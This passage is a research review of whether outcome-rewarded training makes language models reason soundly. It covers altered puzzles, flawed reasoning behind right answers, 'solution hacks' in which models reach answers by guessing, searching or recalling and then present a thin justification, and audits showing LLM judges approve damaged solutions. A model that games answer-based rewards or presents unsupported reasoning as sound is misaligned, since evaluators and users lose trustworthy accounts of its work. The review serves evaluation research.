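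| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 50.7 / 46.7 | 36.0 / 32.0 | 73.3 / 52.8 |

The reasoning model did worse in 17 of these 18 comparisons. Many of the differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty (3 to 8 points for most scores), but the Qwen3 gaps are much larger.

Jang and colleagues instead prefer a score that counts only attempts in which the model noticed the altered condition. GPT-4o-mini judged this by checking whether the first 15 paragraphs contained something similar to the correct solution. This check selects attempts that are already going well. In a short response, the first 15 paragraphs may include the whole solution, which would favour the ordinary models. The table uses plain accuracy, which avoids this problem.

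Four of the six pairs are a single model with its thinking mode off and on. Both modes had the same training, so the difference must come from writing a long trace. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's thinking after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5% but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. More reasoning can also help on altered problems. On the MATH-500 set, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 26.5% at low effort to 38.5% at high effort.

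The most relevant evidence about outcome rewards comes from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained with a reward for correct answers alone. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 43.0% on the altered AIME problems, compared with 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But Jang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models as baselines, and their dataset tests whether a model follows unusual instructions, so the Instruct model's extra training may account for its lead. They acknowledge that they did not establish which part of reinforcement learning causes the rigidity.

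### Faulty answers and suspected misprints

Some of ReasoningTrap's answer keys are wrong. One problem asks for all real numbers $x \neq 1$ that satisfy

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2$$

The answer key for one problem gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is a solution. Another key gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can equal 1/84. A third problem asks for the least value of $a+b$ when $b$ can be any number above 1, so there is no least value. These are three of the six mathematics examples printed in the paper. Six examples are too few to estimate the error rate in the dataset, but such errors could distort the comparison. In the first problem, a model that checks its solutions and rejects −1 loses a point that a less careful model may get.

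A model may also notice an altered condition and take it for a misprint, which is different from missing it. If a question repeats the wording of the Fibonacci puzzle but makes the rabbits permanently infertile, the person asking may well have made a mistake. Jang and colleagues list distrust of the input as one of three patterns in the wrong solutions, along with reading too much into a problem and attending to only some of its conditions.

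Jang and colleagues tested this by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typographical errors and that it had to follow the instructions. Depending on the wording, the thinking mode's accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7% on the altered AIME problems, and from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5% on the altered MATH-500 problems. They emphasise that the rigidity persisted, but the best wording brought the thinking mode almost level with the ordinary mode's 43.4% on AIME and closed about 60% of the gap on MATH-500. Distrust of the input may therefore explain much of the difference between the two modes, although picking the best of three wordings exaggerates the effect, and a fair comparison would have given the ordinary mode the same hint.

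### The same easy problem in a new setting

A better control for difficulty is to move the edited problem to a setting that doesn't resemble the famous original. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did this for 64 of the 97 puzzles they had made trivial. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour.

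The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2. When divided by 3, the three counts start with remainders 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting shifts all three remainders by the same amount, so they stay different. If all the chameleons had one colour, the other two counts would both be 0 and have the same remainder.

In the edited version, there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and all of them become maroon. The third version has the same logic but is about football fans, of whom 31 support Spurs, 31 support Arsenal and 49 support Chelsea. When fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team.

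Every model that Malek and colleagues tested on these problems did better in the new setting than on the edited famous puzzle. They conclude that memorization of the originals caused at least part of the failure. The logic is the same in both versions, so difficulty can't easily explain the gap, but a suspected misprint could. A reader who knows the chameleon puzzle may suspect that the 15 should have been 13, whereas the football puzzle has no familiar version to compare it with.

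Swapping definitions also keeps the difficulty the same. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is who from what they say. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on such puzzles. When they then switched the roles so that knights lied, accuracy fell to nearly zero. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example solutions or answers, so a model can become rigid without any outcome reward.

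### Riddles without the trick

Human results are another check on difficulty. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the answer doesn't depend on a trick.

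Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, and 100 adults each answered three genuine and three altered riddles.

| Accuracy (%) | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

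People found the altered riddles much easier, so the models' lower scores can't simply mean that the alterations made the riddles harder. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models with nearly perfect scores on well-known puzzles did worse than people on altered versions.

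Fascendini and colleagues also tested recall, by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and measuring how closely it reproduced the rest. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of solving the original riddle were 1.43 times as high, but the odds of solving its altered version were only 0.76 times as high. With that increase in recall, a model that would otherwise solve an altered riddle half the time would solve it 43% of the time. General weakness at riddles would lower both scores, so this is good evidence that memorizing the original riddles interfered with solving the altered ones.

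In the human comparison, Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorized solution to rely on. The results show that the altered riddles are easy, but not whether people who know the originals by heart would make the same mistake.

The wording also encourages a search for tricks. Asking "How is this possible?" about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday suggests that something needs explaining. People saw the same wording and usually weren't misled by it, but the models had only one sentence for their explanation, which left little room to say that the question seemed odd. Fascendini and colleagues also report that no model used a thinking mode, so the study is useful evidence about 2026 models but doesn't test the long reasoning traces that outcome rewards encourage.

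### Testing the starting model too

None of these studies gave the same hard perturbations to a model immediately before and after outcome-rewarded training, so they can't show whether that training makes a model more rigid. Running Malek and colleagues' comparison at both points would come closest to testing this. Suppose, hypothetically, that the starting model solves 50% of the edited famous puzzles and 55% of the same puzzles in a new setting, and that the trained model solves 60% and 80%. Both scores have improved, but the gap between them has grown from 5 to 20 points. The model has become better at the logic and also more easily misled by a familiar problem. Telling both models that the wording is intentional would reduce errors caused by treating the edits as misprints.

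The result may depend on the training problems. In a small controlled experiment, *Select and Improve* (2026) took models that already had more than one way of reasoning and trained them with reinforcement learning on a mixture of two problem types, evaluation and inversion. The models learned to match the reasoning to the problem and reached nearly perfect accuracy, even when 90% of the training problems were of one type. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to choose between methods if the training problems require a choice. If the familiar method always works in training, the model isn't rewarded for checking whether it applies.

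## How often right answers rest on unsound reasoning

Altering a problem tests a model's method indirectly, by checking whether the model still gets the right answer. Researchers can also read the model's solution to the original problem. A right answer is good evidence of understanding only if the steps leading to it are sound, and people who check those steps often find that they aren't.

At least three faults can lie behind a right answer. An *invalid step* is one that doesn't follow, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. With a *missing step*, the model states a result that it should have derived. The third is a valid search that avoids what the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. A model took the sixth root, about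 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied sequences of six until one gave the right product. The model found the primes by trial, although nothing in its solution is false.

### Six kinds of flawed solution

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked mainly for invalid and missing steps. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO, rewarding only right final answers. The model then made four attempts at each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training read the solutions and sorted the flawed ones with right answers into six classes.

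| Class | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero, which it isn't | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes the right result after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
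| Outcome irrelevance | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In a separate count, the annotators judged the reasoning flawed in 152 of the model's 403 right answers, or 38%. The share was much higher on harder problems. For this model and a second one combined, it was 14% on MATH-500 and 53% on OlympiadBench.

The 38% includes both minor and serious flaws. AIME contestants submit only a number, and the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, not to write a proof. A contestant who divides by $x$ without stating that $x$ is nonzero has still solved the problem. Miracle Steps and numerical coincidences are more serious because they leave the answer without support. If the table's 43 cases of these two flaws came from the same 403 answers, they account for about a tenth of those answers.

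In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis, which turns $(x, y)$ into $(-x, 2-y)$. After six rounds, the point is at $(-7, -1)$, and the question is where it started. The outcome-trained model mistook each of the three operations for a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, $(-7, -1)$, because every two rounds return the point to where it was. The second model noticed this and gave the same answer for a valid reason, but it made a slip while checking, so its solution also counts as flawed.

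Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed solutions. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which every solution they had checked that reached the right answer was flawed, using solutions from their own model. They then had annotators read one solution per problem from each of four 2025 models. The annotators found flaws in the solutions behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are for problems chosen because they invite flawed solutions. o4-mini's rate may also be too high, because the model left out so many steps that the annotators had trouble judging its solutions.

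To find out where Miracle Steps come from, Mang and colleagues had their own model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They consider memorization a likely contributor, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. A memorized answer should also usually rank first, not just in the top 64.

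### Rewarding the steps

The second model had the same base model and training as the first, except for the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme, or *rubric*, for each training problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it. That score replaced the outcome reward.

On AIME 2024, Mang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts was right and Gemini considered its reasoning sound. The model trained on outcomes solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained on rubrics solved 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

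However, the 71% figure leaves out every flawed solution to which Gemini had given full marks. Mang and colleagues reason, correctly, that a rubric reward can't correct a flaw that the rubric misses, but this exclusion means they measured the drop only where their method could have worked. The annotators' verdicts show a smaller change, from 152 flawed solutions among 403 right answers (38%) after outcome training to 153 among 457 (33%) after rubric training. This difference could be due to chance. If both models had the same number of attempts, as seems likely, rubric training increased the number of sound solutions from 251 to 304 and left the number of flawed ones almost unchanged.

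Gemini, acting as judge, flagged 388 solutions, of which the annotators considered 93 (24%) sound. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations and report a precision of 98.1%, but that precision applies to the solutions it accepted.

### Solutions before and after training

Mang and colleagues didn't audit the model before training, so their results can't show whether outcome rewards made its reasoning more or less sound. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, compared reasoning before and after training in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model they trained with GRPO on GSM8K.

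They distinguish a *coherent* trace, which has no errors in its steps, from a *valid* one, which is logically sound as a whole. A proof that handles even numbers correctly but omits odd ones is coherent but not valid. They measured coherence because they could not practically check validity on a large scale. GPT-4o translated each solution into formal logic and checked it for false premises, wrong rules (including missing steps), arithmetic mistakes and format errors. A solution with none of these counted as coherent.

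On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were coherent, compared with 0% for the starting model. The 0% is true by definition, because Samineni and colleagues counted every solution with a wrong answer as incoherent. The comparison is more useful on problems that both models solved, where the trained model's solutions were coherent more often than the starting model's, at rates of up to 96%.

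This suggests that outcome rewards can improve the steps as well as the answers, but the measurement is poor. GPT-4o labeled only 57.8% of a test set correctly, and always answering "no error" would have been right about half the time, because half the solutions had no errors. Samineni and colleagues conclude that better local coherence doesn't guarantee a valid solution. The warning is sensible, but it follows from their definitions, because they didn't measure validity or the coherence of solutions with wrong answers.

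*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares several rewards on the same small model and gives an example of right answers and sound reasoning not always occurring together. Rewarding only the steps often led to solutions that were plausible line by line but contradicted themselves as a whole. Rewarding only the answer left mistakes in derivations and arithmetic. A mixture of the two produced fewer catastrophic errors.

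Training may do little to improve reasoning on hard problems. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning in solutions with right answers. The reasoning was worse on problems that the model being trained had rarely solved beforehand, and it stayed bad throughout training on the hard problems that the model failed to learn. We'd expect this if guesses earn most of the rewards on such problems.

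Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted reasoning mistakes in GSM8K problems. At 13 points during the outcome-rewarded training of OLMo-2-1B, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to detect the mistakes. The probes' score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's internal signs of a mistake therefore became no clearer, though it may have learned to use them better.

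### A right answer by the wrong method

Ren and colleagues study the fault that checking individual steps is most likely to miss, which they call a *solution hack*. A solution hack reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the skill the problem was meant to test with a shortcut that experts wouldn't accept for that problem. Numerical search, guessing a formula and recalling an answer can all be hacks. In one physics example, the model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. When its derivation stalled, it recalled that the shape was a parabola and added a two-line justification.

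Three language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, read each solution without seeing the right answer and voted on whether it was a hack. They flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% for contest problems, and 37.4% for HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of very hard expert-written questions.

Contrary to the definition, these rates include solutions with wrong answers, so they don't measure how often right answers rest on hacks. Also, only strong models answered the easy problems, while all eleven models in the study, including some weak ones, answered the others. With just the strongest current model of each family, the rates still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%. This agrees with the rise that human annotators found in the much smaller Qwen model.

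For right answers, Ren and colleagues calculate an adjusted accuracy, which counts only solutions that are right and not flagged:

$$\text{adjusted accuracy} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - h)$$

where $h$ is the flagged share of right answers. On 1,000 problems, GPT-5.5 would give 481 right answers. The detector would flag 21.0% of them, or 101, which leaves 380 and an adjusted accuracy of 38.0%.

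| Model | Right (%) | Flagged share of right answers (%) | Right and not flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third, but such small differences in rank aren't reliable. Each model answered only about 330 contest and HLE problems, and GPT-4.1's 44.1% is about 15 of 34 right answers. The voting rules also favour the three models that serve as judges. A judge never votes on its own solutions, so the detector flags one only if both other judges agree. For any other model, two votes out of three are enough.

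### Checking the detector against experts

Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with doctorates in mathematics, physics or chemistry label 300 solutions blind, with one expert per solution. The published comparison with the detector covers 293 of them.

| | Experts: hack | Experts: not a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged it | 63 | 32 |
| Detector didn't flag it | 40 | 158 |

The experts confirmed 103 hacks, or 35% of the sample, but this isn't an estimate of how common hacks are, because the sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier detector had flagged. The final detector found 63 of the 103, or 61%. It also flagged 32 solutions that the experts accepted, so about a third of its 95 flags were wrong.

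Some hacks were hard to spot without redoing the work. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The earlier detector accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was $23^2 \times 1867$.

Because the detector missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged only 32 solutions, Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds. That is true of the total in this sample, where the detector flagged 95 solutions and 103 were hacks, but a flag on any one solution is only moderate evidence that it is a hack. If the same proportions applied to GPT-5.5's right answers, about 34 of the 101 flagged ones would not be hacks, and about 77 of the 380 others would be. Its adjusted accuracy would then be about 34% instead of 38%.

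The total could also be too high if hacks are less common outside this sample. At the detector's error rates in this sample, wrong flags would outnumber missed hacks if fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. Ren and colleagues do have further evidence that they undercount hacks. When they corrected the earlier detector's results for how they had drawn the sample, the estimates rose in every subject, including from about 13% to 22% in physics. But this correction covers both right and wrong answers, while adjusted accuracy depends only on the right ones.

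### When searching is a legitimate method

One objection is that trying out possibilities is a normal part of solving problems. Mathematicians test small cases, and a complete list of cases can be a proof. Ren and colleagues reply that whether a technique is legitimate depends on its role in the solution. A model can use enumeration if the problem calls for it and the model covers every case, and it can test candidates if the test rules out the alternatives.

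In one of their chemistry examples, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, calculated its metal content, found that it matched and stopped. It never checked thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled both out. The answer was right, but the reasoning hadn't shown that no other salt would fit.

The same argument doesn't work for the six primes, which Ren and colleagues present as a typical hack. A number has only one factorization into primes, so any six primes with the right product must be the answer. The model's check was conclusive, and its search would also work for another product of six consecutive primes of that size. The method meets the working sense of understanding, even if the problem's author had a more elegant solution in mind. Some flagged solutions therefore show only that the model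 didn't use the intended method.

Checking for hacks is also different from checking for invalid steps. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers, it passed 15% of the hacks and found errors in 53% of the other solutions. A solution can use the right method and still contain a minor error, like the reflection solution with the faulty final check.

### Telling models not to use shortcuts

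If models can derive the answers they reach by hacks, they should do so when told not to use hacks. Ren and colleagues tested this with four instructions on the three models that serve as judges. All four instructions let the model say it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The table shows the results for the mildest and the strictest.

| Instruction | Right (%) | Flagged, of all solutions (%) | Right and not flagged (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
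|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| Derive the answer, but search exhaustively if no derivation exists | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Name the method first, then mark every guessed step | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost score came from shortcuts. The results for the mild instruction support this, since it nearly halved the flags without lowering adjusted accuracy. The strict instruction is weaker evidence because it also discouraged sound answers. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and 3.4 of those came from solutions that the detector would have accepted. On contest mathematics, another instruction raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that models sometimes use a shortcut on problems they could have solved properly.

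Ren and colleagues suspect that outcome-rewarded training encourages hacking, because a guess can earn a reward and giving up can't. They leave the training experiment that would test this to others. Their own results are mixed. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a long reasoning trace before answering, had the highest hacking rate. Rates fell from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, but rose from 20.4% to 35.2% between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. We can't tell what caused either trend without knowing how the developers changed the training.

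### Experts grading whole proofs

A right answer earns few points by itself when the task is to write a proof. Graders at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) award up to 7 points for each of six problems, and they deduct most of those points if a solution has an essential gap. Proof competitions are therefore a good test of whether a model can write sound reasoning when the score depends on it.

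Models have improved quickly on this test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that the best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) scored just under 5% on it. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google DeepMind's result was officially certified.

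For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team had language models grade the proofs and then reviewed the grades by hand. The table compares the results with scores on contest problems that ask only for a final answer. The last column shows how often a model didn't claim to have a proof when asked to prove a false statement, which the team made by altering a statement from a recent research paper.

| Model | Final answers (%) | USAMO 2026 proofs (%) | False statements not "proved" (%) |
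|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 |

Final-answer scores are a poor guide to proof quality here. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are 7.5 points apart on final answers and 27.4 points apart on proofs. The two tests use different problems, and six USAMO problems are too few for a reliable ranking, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, but a gap this large is unlikely to be only noise.

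GPT-5.4 earned 95.2% for its USAMO proofs, but when asked to prove the false statements, it claimed to prove 62% of them, and every such proof must contain an error. This doesn't contradict the high USAMO score, because a request to prove a statement suggests that it is true, and the mathematics is more advanced than in an olympiad. But it shows that a model can write sound proofs of true statements and still miss errors in its own argument, a weakness that olympiad problems don't test.

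At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The language models that checked the proofs had estimated about 32 points, overestimating only on those two problems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test on the same problems with a stricter standard, which gave 7 points for a complete proof and none if an essential step was missing. Language models graded the proofs, and three past medalists reviewed the grades. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while models below the frontier failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs as agents.

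These results show that the best models of 2026 can write complete, sound solutions to new and very hard problems, but not how often such a model reasons soundly when only the final answer counts, or that outcome rewards taught it to write proofs. Moshkov and colleagues trained one of their three models with rewards for the quality of its proofs, and their system generated hundreds of attempts per problem before choosing one to submit.

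## Repeated sampling, and whether automatic judges check the reasoning

Reading a model's solutions can show whether it reached its answers through sound reasoning, but not whether training let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. To test that, researchers give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem and count how many problems each model solves at least once. More attempts also give each model more chances to guess correctly, so some researchers have a language model judge the reasoning behind each right answer, which makes the result depend on how accurate those judgments are.

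### Calculating pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts reaches the right answer. Making exactly $k$ attempts at a problem would give a very noisy estimate, because the result is either a success or a failure. Researchers therefore make a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the $c$ right answers and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

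The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 4 of 64 attempts are right, then

$$\text{pass@}16 = 1 - \frac{48\times 47\times 46\times 45}{64\times 63\times 62\times 61} \approx 0.69$$

while pass@1 is only 4/64, or 0.06. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

In the judged version, $c$ counts only the right answers whose reasoning a judge has approved. If the judge approves one of the four, the score at $k=16$ falls to $1-48/64 = 0.25$. At $k=64$, both versions still equal 1, because the sample contains all 64 attempts, including the approved one. When $k$ equals $n$, the judge can lower the score only by rejecting every right answer to a problem.

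Which of two models has the higher pass@$k$ can depend on $k$. Suppose a starting model solves each problem in one half of a test set in 30% of its attempts and each problem in the other half in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

### Starting models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained with rewards for correct answers, using several mathematics benchmarks and similar tests on code and on problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics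 questions, the 32B starting model was ahead by about 9 points at $k=128$.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reward-driven training makes a model's existing solutions more likely but doesn't add new ones. They found that the starting models were already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. By contrast, they found that a model can learn new ways of solving problems by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

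Lucky guesses could explain part of the starting models' advantage. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even blind guessing would solve 6% of the problems in 64 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the responses that reached the right answer on problems a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from the starting model and 23 of 25 from the trained one. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. This supports their view, but the sample is tiny for AIME, where guessing matters most.

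Code offers a second check because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests, but the evidence from code conflicts. Yue and colleagues report that starting models overtake trained ones on code too, while AceReason-Nemotron, another reinforcement-trained model, stayed ahead of its starting model on recent coding problems, according to its developers.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, training makes the model more reliable, which is a real improvement rather than a proxy gain. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, so it helps to make that solution the usual answer. Yang found that improved reliability was also the main gain in the 20 released models.

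### Requiring sound reasoning as well

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k flatters the starting model by counting right answers with flawed reasoning. They proposed *CoT-Pass@k*, the judged version of the metric. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for the reasoning trace.)

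One of their examples is an AIME 2024 problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola $x^2/20 - y^2/24 = 1$ and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model has to find the largest number that is below the squared diagonal $BD^2$ for every such rhombus. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus had to be a square, which would give $BD^2 = 960$. It then placed the crossing point of the diagonals at $(a/2, a/2)$ instead of at the origin, where $a$ is the length of a diagonal, and treated that point as lying on the hyperbola. This second mistake changed the result to 480, which is the right answer, so pass@k counts the solution as a success.

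Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with outcome rewards. The judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked each solution three times. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more valuable because the exam is newer than the starting model. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the starting model soon found solutions that the judge approved. There was no advantage on Minerva.

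They also give a mathematical argument. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound one ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an unsound one. With many attempts per problem, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training on average favours sound reasoning, although the reward depends only on the answer. With $p=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the averages are about +1.46 and −0.36.

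This is a precise version of the argument that sound derivations earn more reward than guesses, and it has the same weakness. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ may not exceed $\beta$ on every problem and that the argument covers only the training problems. The same algebra works for any property that correlates with right answers, not just soundness, and Wen and colleagues also use it to explain why solutions get longer during training.

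So the case for the trained model depends mainly on the automatic judge, whose verdicts Wen and colleagues checked by hand on some of the hardest problems.

### Inserting errors to test the judge

A more systematic test is to damage sound solutions deliberately and check whether the judge detects the damage. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) did this with 720 solutions that had reached the right answer. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, wrote the solutions in thinking mode. The problems came from AIME 2026 (in English, Portuguese and Turkish), a 2026 Turkish olympiad and Portuguese school exams.

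A program made four damaged copies of each solution. One example is the lottery problem from AIME 2024. Its original solution counts 90, 24 and 1 winning draws, adds them up to 115 and gives the answer 116. Three judges assessed every copy three times without seeing the right answer, and the majority decided. The judges used the instructions written by Wen and colleagues, and "R1-distill" in the table is the judge from that study.

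| Edit | Effect on the lottery solution | Accepted by V4-Flash (%) | Accepted by Qwen3.6 (%) | Accepted by R1-distill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number in the middle changed | 24 becomes 25, but the answer is still 116 | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | Stops early, then gives 116 | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | Derives 116, then answers 117 | 18 | 34 | 71 |
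| Wrong answer used throughout | Every 116 becomes 117 | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning led to a drop of only 3 to 8 points, and even that may overstate how well the judges detect missing steps, because the deletion left a visible break in the text. Changing only the final answer had a much larger effect.

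In the last two rows, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 both accepted solutions that used the wrong answer throughout more often than solutions where the answer was changed only at the end, Qwen3.6 by 20 points. Using the wrong answer throughout damages more of the solution, but it removes the contradiction between the reasoning and the answer. This suggests that both judges mainly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, rather than whether the mathematics was correct.

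R1-distill accepted most of the wrong answers either way. This suggests that the judge checks very little, although accepting wrong answers can't directly inflate CoT-Pass@k, which counts only right answers. Its verdicts were also unstable, since 22% of the unedited solutions that received three verdicts got both approvals and rejections.

Wen and colleagues also reported results under a stricter rule, which requires all three approvals, and took the trained model's high scores as a sign of rigorous reasoning. In the audit, R1-distill accepted 36% of the unedited solutions under this rule and 67% of those with the last quarter missing. R1-distill often gave no verdict, which the rule counts as a rejection. A high score under the strict rule may therefore partly reflect how easily the judge reaches a verdict.

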